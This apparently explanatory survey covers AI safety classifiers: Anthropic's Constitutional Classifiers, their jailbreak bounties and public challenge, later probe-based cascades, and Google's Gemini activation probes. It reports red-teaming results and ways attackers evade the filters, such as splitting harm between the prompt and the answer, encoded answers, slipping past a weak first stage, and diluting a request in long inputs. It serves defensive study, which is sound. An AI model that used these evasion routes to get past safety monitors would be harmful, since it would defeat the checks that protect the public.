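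Changing the rules takes more work with this method than with a guard model that reads its policy from the prompt, because the developer has to generate new data and retrain the classifier. But this can be quick. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic put the time at 30 to 40 minutes for a new classifier and one or two hours for evaluation, though it could take days longer for the classifier to reach users.

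### An input check and an output check that can stop midway

The system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned from Claude models. The input classifier reads everything the user has sent, wrapped in a description of the task, and predicts whether the next word should be "harmful" or "not". The output classifier reads the answer as the chat model writes it and produces a new score after every token. If a score crosses the threshold, the service stops the answer.

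Training the output classifier raises a question that a classifier of finished texts avoids: what should the score be halfway through an answer that will turn harmful later? Sharma and colleagues train it to predict, from the words so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the prediction at token t is a mixture:

p(t) = (1 − ω) · s(t) + ω · max[s(1), …, s(t)]

Here s(t) is the classifier's score at token t, between 0 and 1, and the second term is the highest score so far. The second term matches how the service uses the classifier, because a single score over the threshold ends the answer, even if the rest would have been harmless. But training on the highest score alone corrects only one token in each answer, which can make learning unstable. The weight ω therefore rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The later streaming version of Qwen3Guard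 instead uses separate labels for individual tokens.

The team also checked whether the output classifier stopped answers early enough. Of 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system blocked 96.7%. For each answer blocked by the output classifier, the team kept only the text that would have appeared before the service stopped it, and asked a language model whether that text was already harmful. The model classified it as harmful in 117 cases, about 1.2% of all attempts.

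The output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so it may be unable to interpret an answer written in a code that the user set up beforehand. Anthropic trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes. In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier.

Sharma and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes by replaying a random tenth of the prompts that paid attackers had written against the prototype. A helpful-only model gave a usable harmful answer to about 16% of them. This rate was probably low because the attackers had heavily reworded their questions. Ordinary safety training reduced the rate to 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

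### The pre-release bounty

Those prompts came from a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws. Anthropic announced it in August 2024, offering early access to an unreleased safety system and up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output.

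HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes, handled the submissions. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. Each had to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype classifiers, to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions with a single jailbreak method. A language model graded the answers against a list of points that a helpful-only model typically included, and an answer passed if it earned at least half of the helpful-only model's score. Participants learned which answers had passed and could resubmit once.

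None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as a helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. The paper's "over 3,000 hours" is the cautious end of an estimate based on usage logs and calibrated on participants' own accounts of their time. The estimated total was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

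The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to ship it. The bounty is therefore good evidence that a classifier can make universal jailbreaks hard to find when its operator accepts a very high refusal rate, but weak evidence about how a practical filter would perform. The paper also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, either by turning the question into an innocuous one or by producing long answers that happened to collect points. It concludes that many passing answers were less useful than their scores suggest. But a grader that confuses general knowledge with usable instructions can also score answers too low, and the paper acknowledges both kinds of error.

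The software around the output classifier let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier fired, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak.

### The 86% and 4.4% figures, and what they cost

For the next version, the team expanded the harmless constitution, narrowed the constitution's focus to chemical weapons, and recalibrated the thresholds. It built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Sonnet used before. The team then generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining published techniques, text transformations and attacks devised by Anthropic's own testers. Anthropic reported in February 2025 that 86% of these prompts succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added.

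The 86% success rate applies only to prompts that could get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, because the team had discarded the rest. The 4.4% is more impressive than the same result on familiar attacks would be, since 5,681 of the attempts used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions. However, every prompt was fixed in advance, so the test did not cover real attackers, who see what fails and try something else.

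The team measured false refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, meaning that a sample of this size could not rule out chance. An increase of this size would still matter for a large service, since it would block 380,000 requests in the invented day.

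The classifiers affected some users more than the average suggests. In 1,000 chemistry conversations that Sharma and colleagues selected from WildChat, the chat model by itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times their rate on general traffic. The false-positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. The researchers attribute the difference to the classifier's limited grasp of advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

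| Version | Built from | Scope | Refusals of Claude.ai traffic | How Anthropic tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All CBRN weapons | about 44% | Bounty with 183 active participants |
| Improved, broad | Claude 3.5 Haiku | All CBRN weapons | about 1.74% | Replay of prompts from the bounty |
| Improved, narrow | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts |

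The often-quoted 0.38% refusal figure is for the narrow version of the classifiers. The broad version refused about four and a half times as much, and nobody had attacked it directly.

Running the classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the chat model's computing cost. Sharma and colleagues based this estimate on Anthropic's list prices and the average length of 1,000 real exchanges, not measurements of a running system. The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input, including the earlier conversation and any documents, and 600 of output, so input made up about 97% of what the classifiers read. In the same paper, filters that simply prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge the text all cost more, refused more ordinary traffic and stopped fewer jailbreaks than the two fine-tuned classifiers.

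### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a demonstration version. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time, and an automated grader showed whether they had passed. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a user who complained that the company was getting the community to do its work for nothing. On 5 February, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

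Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. When the first of them succeeded, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, posted that no one had yet found a universal jailbreak, according to The Decoder (2025). On 13 February, after reviewing the submissions, Anthropic reported that one of the four methods was universal and another was borderline. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of effort. The 339 includes only people who passed the first question.

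According to the safeguards report, each winner needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Participants who had already answered the other seven questions still needed at least three hours of active effort for the last one, which suggests that their methods did not transfer smoothly. On most questions, passing answers scored well below those of a helpful-only model. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that jailbreaks degrade a model's answers, but notes that participants moved on once an answer passed and had no reason to improve it.

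The challenge favoured attackers because a grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left its filters unchanged for the whole week. Real attackers would have no grader, and the company could update its filters in response. Even so, one week of public effort produced a universal jailbreak, which months of a closed bounty had not. It is unclear from the challenge whether the filter, the questions or the larger number of participants explains the different result.

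### Objections and replies

The most obvious complaint about the paper is that Anthropic wrote the questions, built the grader, chose the pass mark and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. This is partly answered by the fact that the attackers were outsiders with money at stake, and the challenge was open to all. Sharma and colleagues also thank the UK's AI Security Institute and two companies that test AI systems, Haize Labs and Gray Swan, for attacking earlier prototypes. For the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge the UK institute, its American counterpart, CAISI, and the research group FAR.AI. Readers cannot tell from these acknowledgements what the groups found.

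The paper treats its narrow domain as a choice, saying the method works for any topic for which someone can write a constitution. It demonstrated this only by narrowing the topic from all CBRN weapons to chemical weapons. A dual-use field such as computer security would be harder. The tests also covered only a chatbot answering preset questions, and the paper leaves open how well the method works in other settings.

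The paper responds to concerns about false refusals and computing demands mostly by citing trends. In its experiments, more harmless categories and larger classifiers reduced false refusals, and the researchers expected further gains as models improved. But larger classifiers also need more computing power, which makes the second problem worse. The paper doesn't claim that classifiers are enough by themselves, and recommends monitoring and rapid fixes for jailbreaks that get through.

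### Deployment on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first put the method into a product on 22 May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy requires AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had reached that point, but it could no longer rule it out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, stayed at the lower ASL-2 standard. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted at the time that such policies were voluntary in the United States.

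The deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Their constitution had three categories instead of two: prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and uses that might be legitimate but are relevant to the threat. The classifiers were not meant to stop narrow jailbreaks or to keep users from learning a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

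This limits what the earlier tests can show about the deployed system. The public challenge had used chemistry questions, and Anthropic states that the production classifiers were smaller and aimed at a lower false-positive rate, so they might be less robust. For the release candidate, it reported automated tests instead. The classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts that applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions. They blocked 98.3% of successful attacks saved from the bounty, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that the participants had failed to break. They also blocked 72.3% of the prompts or answers in a test of practical virology knowledge, even though that test leaves out some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic presents this last result as evidence of coverage, but a virologist with similar questions would probably see it as a high refusal rate.

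Anthropic could switch off certain classifiers for such users if their organisation passed a manual check of its legitimacy, security and record, but it continued to monitor their use. For everyone else, it said false positives were inevitable and expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, though it gave no figure.

Before the launch, Anthropic ran another invitation-only bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the new classifiers in place (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). It then moved the programme to Opus 4 and kept it open, with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000. Participants and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had a remedy for each.

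The usual remedy was to have a language model write many variations of a reported jailbreak and retrain the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from the original bounty, training on variations of the earlier half cut the jailbreak success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the false-positive rate on GPQA's biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could reverse this rise, but a quick patch against attackers can block more of biologists' harmless questions.

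In its safeguards report, Anthropic expects effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. That could be tolerable for the slow, amateur project Anthropic had in mind, because a jailbreak that stops working after a day or two would leave the project unfinished. This limit is less reassuring if someone could get a usable plan in a single sitting, and Anthropic says it cannot be confident how likely that is. A later Anthropic risk report still lists real-time classifiers among the protections for its ASL-3 models.

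## Constitutional Classifiers++: cheaper filters that read the whole exchange (2026)

Attackers could evade Anthropic's 2025 design because it judged prompts and responses separately, and each could look harmless on its own. At ICLR 2026, Cunningham and colleagues presented a successor that reads both sides of a conversation together and uses far less computing power. They built it in steps and paid outsiders to attack each version, so the paper reports the results of each change separately.

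Attacks that disguise a request or an answer also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Under two such jailbreaks, its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3%. Guessing would give about 25%, since each question has four options. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get poor advice. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured by this, because the damage varied so much between the two methods that a third might do hardly any.

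### One classifier for both sides

The exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the prompt and the answer so far. Rereading the whole conversation for every batch would be slow, so the service uses prompt caching, which stores the classifier's intermediate results for the text already processed so that only the new part has to be computed.

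The team found that its usual input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on examples generated from a written constitution, worked well on whole exchanges without special training. In the older design, a smaller model checked the answers, so using the Haiku-sized model for both prompts and answers increased the filter's computation by 50%.

To compare the two designs, the team set both classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. They ran a bounty much like the 2024 one, with the same pass mark but eight forbidden questions instead of ten. The paper counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it meets that mark on more than five of the eight questions, a less strict standard than universality.

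Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 attempts. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own account. In the exchange classifier, participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities over 226,000 attempts, and the only one that worked on all eight questions took 100 hours to find. The number found per attempt fell by a little over half. The older design was guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the new one Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference in models matters little, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a guarded system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

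### A cheap first check on everything

The next version recovered the extra computing cost with a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 forerunner from the same company, give the cost of such a system as

total cost = c₁ + f · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage on all traffic and f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. Harmful traffic is so rare that the formula ignores it.

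The first stage of the 2026 cascade is an internal model, and the second is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first has about a third of the second's size and cost. The team set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own red-teaming data, and about 10% of traffic crosses it and goes to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so escalating less traffic would save little. Even with no escalation, the cost would fall only to 0.33.

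The whole system needed 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. The newer second-stage classifier and changes to the software that runs it cut computing threefold on their own. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, whereas the simple calculation gives 2.3. Both inputs to that calculation are approximate, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures.

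*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer networks, describes the ideal case for a cascade, in which the two stages err independently. The cascade's recall is then the product of the two stages' recalls, and its false-positive rate is the product of their false-positive rates. Two stages that each catch 95% of attacks would together catch about 90%, which is why the first stage's threshold has to be low. In return, the cascade raises far fewer false alarms than either stage would alone. But if the second stage repeats the mistakes of the first, it adds nothing.

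The second stage of the 2026 cascade, run alone, flags 0.1% of WildChat. With the first stage screening out 90% of harmless traffic, the cascade would flag 0.01% if the two stages' errors were fully independent and 0.1% if they were identical. In production, it refused 0.036% of queries. The comparison is loose because WildChat and Anthropic's own traffic are different collections, but it suggests that the two stages share some of their mistakes, as might be expected of language models trained in the same way for the same task.

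Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point to a second weakness. A request that the first stage scores as harmless never reaches the stronger classifier, so an attacker only has to get past the weaker one. OpenAI has used a first stage that identifies the topic of a conversation, whereas Anthropic's looks for harmful exchanges from the start.

### A classifier made from the model's own activations

Since the first stage was responsible for most of the cascade's cost, the team replaced it with an activation probe. Each layer of a language model produces a list of activations for every token it processes. The probe joins the lists from all layers into one long list, ψ(t) for the token at position t, and computes a weighted sum:

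z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

p(t) = σ(z(t)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

W contains one learned weight for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The sum z(t), called a logit, can be any number. The function σ converts it into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, based on the text up to that token. A logit of zero gives a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts only W and b, not the chat model. Because the activations are specific to one model, each new chat model needs its own probe.

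Trained in the simplest way, this classifier performs poorly, and Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. The first is to average the logits over the latest M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

The team averaged logits over a window of M = 16 tokens. Suppose fifteen tokens in a row have a logit of −4 and the next one, perhaps the name of a poison, has a logit of +10. That token alone would give a probability above 99.99%, but the average over all sixteen is −3.1, which gives 4%. Much shorter or longer windows did worse in the team's tests. On live traffic, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, so that the service has to store only one number between tokens.

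The second change is to the loss, the penalty that training minimises. As with the 2025 output classifier, the labels describe whole texts, but the probe must produce a score at every token. Two conversations could open with the same question about pesticides before one moves on to gardening and the other to a nerve agent. A standard loss compares every score with the label of the whole conversation, so it pulls the scores on the shared opening towards 0 in the gardening conversation and towards 1 in the other. The total penalty is smallest at 0.5, so the probe would learn to give a harmless question even odds of belonging to an attack.

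The team's softmax-weighted loss avoids this by giving each position a weight that depends on how harmful the probe currently rates it:

loss = Σ w(t) · ℓ(y, σ(z̄(t)))

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z̄(s)/τ)

The label is y, and p is the probe's probability that the exchange is harmful. The loss ℓ is the standard penalty, −ln p for a harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The sum in the second formula runs over all positions s, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

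For example, if an exchange had only three scored positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and +3, their weights would be about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998.

| Penalty for logits of −4, −4 and +3 | Standard loss (plain average) | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange turns harmful at the third position | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| The exchange is harmless throughout | 1.03 | 3.04 |

In the first row, the probe correctly gives low scores to the harmless opening and a high score where the harm begins. The standard loss penalises the low scores heavily, while the weighted loss hardly penalises them. In the second row, the probe raises one false alarm, which the weighted loss penalises three times as much as the standard loss does. This suits a live filter, since a single high score is enough to end an answer. Both losses still penalise a probe that gives low scores throughout a harmful exchange.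 If all three logits were −4, both losses would be about 4.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to extract CBRN information. None of these red-teamers' attempts had been used in training. When the probe read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small model previously used as the cascade's first stage and nearly as well as the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Removing layers, the averaging or the loss weighting made it worse. The weighted loss also worked better than the blend of current and highest scores that Sharma and colleagues used to train their output classifier.

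The test used recorded attacks, so no attacker was adapting to the probe. The scoring was also lenient, because an attack counted as stopped if the classifier fired at any point, even after the model had given part of a harmful answer. The team says this may understate the attack success rate.

A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier, only one multiplication and one addition per activation. The paper illustrates this with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which it takes to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A probe on that model would need 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier built on the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

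Probes also have to handle long inputs. In the 2025 predecessor, a probe that averaged over an entire prompt performed worse than the smallest language-model classifier in the comparison, because the dangerous part of a long prompt can be a tiny fraction of it. A probe that kept a running average and used its highest value as the final score performed far better, roughly matching a classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) addresses the same problem and also uses a language model as a second stage after the probe.

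### Why averaging two scores helps

Cunningham and colleagues found that fewer attacks succeeded when they averaged the logits of the probe and the Haiku 4.5 classifier than when they used either alone. The combination also beat the average of two language-model classifiers, which takes more compute to run. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked the same jailbreak attempts less similarly than the two language models did, so the probe seems to pick up signals that the others miss, even though it learned from the same kind of data.

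The final system uses slightly unequal weights:

z(final) = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

Suppose the service blocks any exchange with a combined score above zero. If a biology student's question gets +4 from the probe and −6 from the classifier, the combined score is −0.5 and the service answers it. If a disguised attack gets +5 from the probe and −1 from the classifier, the combined score is +2.3 and the service blocks it, though the classifier alone would have let it through. Averaging the two scores reduces both false refusals and missed attacks as long as the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. The team chose the weights for its comparison using the test results, which usually makes a method look better than it is, but equal weights did almost as well.

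The system works in two steps. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score crosses a first threshold, a Haiku 4.5 classifier reads the exchange, and the combined score determines whether the service stops the answer. On real traffic with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Since the probe takes almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 times the compute of running the classifier on every exchange, compared with 0.43 times for the earlier cascade. This matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. In a laboratory comparison, they had cut compute a hundredfold relative to running the classifier on everything. A rate of 5.5% implies a cut of about eighteenfold, so the live system uses more compute on second checks than that test required.

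Anthropic estimates that the filter would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The proportion is probably larger for Sonnet 4.5, which is priced lower, because the second-stage classifier needs the same amount of computing whichever model it guards.

The averaging applies only to exchanges that the probe has sent to the classifier. If an attacker keeps the probe's score low, the classifier never runs, even if it would have given the exchange a high score. The earlier cascade had the same weakness. Anthropic argues that it is hard to exploit here because internal activations are hard to manipulate.

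Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, though they give no figure. A false flag at the first stage only triggers a second check, but the probe has more than half the weight in the final score.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the softmax weighting. Two of its authors had also worked on the 2026 system. In the three-position example, one position carried 99.8% of the weight, and a probe trained this way can learn that a few strong cues are enough. In biology, those cues are often technical terms that researchers and attackers share. The 2026 system's training data already contained plenty of harmless specialist text, yet the false alarms persisted, so He and colleagues looked for the cause in the loss.

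The alternative method scores a conversation by the average of its eight highest windows, so one isolated spike has less influence. In harmless conversations, it also penalises windows whose scores vary widely. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless text, the method raised the share of attacks caught by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The improvement was much smaller on general high-stakes conversations, at about one percentage point or less on the paper's summary measure. Windows that start one token apart share fifteen of their sixteen tokens, so eight high windows can still reflect a single short passage. A 1% false-positive rate is also twenty times the rate at which Anthropic's final system refuses traffic, so the gain could be different at that stricter setting.

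### Four systems and their refusal rates

The team compared all four versions on computing cost, robustness and refusals. The counts of vulnerabilities and attempts come from the individual tests.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
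| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The published refusal figure for the 2025 design was 0.38%, about five times the 0.073% in the first row. Both figures can be right, since they describe different filters and different measurements. The 0.38% was the extra share of conversations refused by the narrow chemical-weapons filter, whose thresholds could add up to half a percentage point of refusals on WildChat. The 0.073% belongs to a newer filter with the same two-classifier structure, which covers all CBRN weapons and whose thresholds the team set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The team measured it as the share of queries refused in the first week after deployment.

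The refusal rate was about five times lower, probably mainly because the limit on false alarms was five times tighter. Counting queries instead of conversations may also have lowered the rate. The wider subject matter should have raised it, since the broad filter of 2025 refused 1.74% of traffic.

According to Anthropic's summary, the new system reduced refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Compared with the older structure at similar thresholds, refusals fell by about 32%, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Most of the reported improvement therefore seems to come from calibration and better training, which would have helped the older structure too.

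The final system also refuses more than the two earlier versions. The probe's difficulty with scientific text could explain some of this, but the measurements also differ. The cascade guarded Opus 4 and the final system guarded Sonnet 4.5, and the two models' users may ask for different things. The 0.050% comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Such a deployment normally scores live traffic without acting on the result, so the figure is probably the share of queries that the system would have refused. It cannot capture how people often rephrase and try again after a refusal. If the increase is real, Anthropic accepted about 14,000 more blocked requests per hundred million in exchange for an eightfold cut in computing.

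None of the four rates is broken down by subject. The 2025 classifiers blocked chemistry conversations far more often than general traffic, so an average of 0.05% doesn't show whether the new system is better for chemists or biologists.

### How strong the evidence of robustness is

In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system and no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues describe these as the strongest results of any system they tested. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts was just over a quarter of the older design's, but it is based on a single discovery.

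An exact test shows how much weight the comparison can bear. The first and last systems together had 14 vulnerabilities in 893,000 attempts, and the last system received 22.2% of those attempts. If both were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up in the last system. The chance that at most one of the 14 did so is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

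A result at least this favourable would therefore occur about 15% of the time even if the new system were no stronger. Researchers usually want a probability below 5% before they treat a difference as established. The 95% confidence interval for one discovery in 198,000 attempts runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older design's rate of 0.0187. If participants had made twice as many attempts and found two vulnerabilities, the same test would have given about 5%.

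The evidence for reading the whole exchange is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the final system in particular. The three systems that read the whole exchange had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design, and the same test gives a probability of about 4.5%. However, this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, and the test treats every attempt as independent. A few skilled people probably find most of the vulnerabilities, so one of them joining or leaving could change a count as small as one or two.

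Anthropic also changed the bounty before testing the two-stage cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. It raised the top reward to $35,000, shifted money from narrower jailbreaks to universal ones, and stopped charging usage credits for attempts. Some of these changes helped attackers, but free attempts may have encouraged people to send many low-effort ones, which would lower the rate per thousand attempts without making the filter stronger. The count of attempts includes only people whose messages the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, a rule meant to exclude those using the free access for something else. The denominator therefore depends partly on the classifier under test.

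The time needed to find a vulnerability doesn't clearly show which system was most robust. The final system had the longest minimum of the four, at 30 hours. But it had only one discovered vulnerability, so its mean was also 30 hours, compared with 33 hours for the two-stage cascade.

Cunningham and colleagues also found in testing that bugs in the software around the classifiers could create effective jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the complete service as well as the models in it. They warn that developers who rely only on automated tests can end up with a filter tuned to a limited set of cases.

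In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented the two-stage cascade as their production-grade system and reported that no attack on it had drawn answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. The most important qualification appears in a footnote to the full paper, which reports that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did discover universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in more than half a million attempts. The paper reports only bounty results for the final system, so Anthropic's statement that no red-teamer had yet discovered a universal jailbreak is weak evidence of how the system would hold up against attackers with those experts' skill and tools.

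## Google's activation probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put activation probes into a public product, but its probes look for cyberattacks instead of weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) describes the work. The probes score what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, including earlier turns of the conversation. Unlike Anthropic's exchange classifier, they don't check the model's answers.

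The team focused on cyber misuse partly because false alarms are hard to avoid there. Attackers' requests resemble those of people defending their own software, and both resemble ordinary coding requests, which are far more common. Gemini also accepts inputs of about a million tokens, so a user can paste in several code repositories along with one question. Probes trained on short prompts often failed on inputs this long.

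### Why long inputs defeat a simple probe

A probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one, most simply by averaging them. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens with a logit of +10 each, and every other token has a logit of −2. If the prompt contains 100 other tokens, the average is +4 and the probe flags the prompt. If the same request is part of a million-token input, the average is −1.999, almost exactly what it would be without the request. In Google's tests, a probe that averaged its scores missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

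Taking the highest score instead avoids this dilution, because harmless text cannot lower a maximum. But every extra token adds a chance of a stray high score. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and token scores were independent, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. The scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real increase is probably smaller.

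The team also tested the highest running average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had used in 2025. Google's version gives each new token half the weight, so the average covers only a few tokens and behaves much like a maximum. It missed 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless inputs.

One probe trained on long inputs did very well, but training took 22 times as much computing because the activations for such long texts do not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The team therefore looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

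### How the designs combine tokens

Google's probes read a single layer halfway through the model, whereas Anthropic's 2026 probe reads every layer. All of Google's probes except the linear ones first pass each token's activations through a small neural network.

An attention probe then computes two numbers for each token, a value v(t) and a relevance r(t), and takes a weighted average of the values:

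score = Σ w(t) · v(t)

w(t) = e^(r(t)) / Σ e^(r(s))

The sum in the second formula runs over all tokens s. The probe has several of these pairs, called heads, and adds up their scores. The weights reduce the influence of irrelevant text, but only to a point. If the harmful tokens in the earlier example have a relevance 5 higher than the rest, each gets about 148 times the weight of a harmless token. Together they hold 99% of the total weight in the 200-token prompt but only 1.5% in the million-token input. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless inputs and missed 87.9% of the long attacks. According to the paper's description of the design, it causes false alarms on long inputs, but in these results it missed attacks instead.

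MultiMax, one of the team's new designs, drops the attention weights and takes each head's highest value from anywhere in the input. It catches nearly all long attacks but is vulnerable to stray high scores. Another new design computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. A lone high score usually counts for less because it is averaged with its neighbours, while a harmful request tends to fill whole windows, which keeps its average high.

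The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs. The team kept two, both of which rely on maxima, much like MultiMax.

| Design | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
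| Linear, highest running average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| MultiMax | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Ten-token windows | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The window design performed almost as well as the probe trained on long inputs. AlphaEvolve's result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts, because the scores that guided its search included errors on long inputs, according to an appendix. MultiMax did much worse with twenty heads, flagging 82.1% of long harmless inputs, perhaps because each extra head adds another maximum that can trigger a false positive.

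### Nine test sets and a weighted threshold

The team trained the probes on 3,175 examples and tested them on nine kinds of input. Four were harmless: ordinary short coding prompts, long inputs padded with code, security questions that resemble attacks (such as how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked), and conversations about security that never turn harmful. The other five were attacks: short ones written or labelled by security experts, long ones, conversations that gradually turn malicious, harmful prompts altered by published jailbreak methods, and harmful prompts disguised by another Gemini model.

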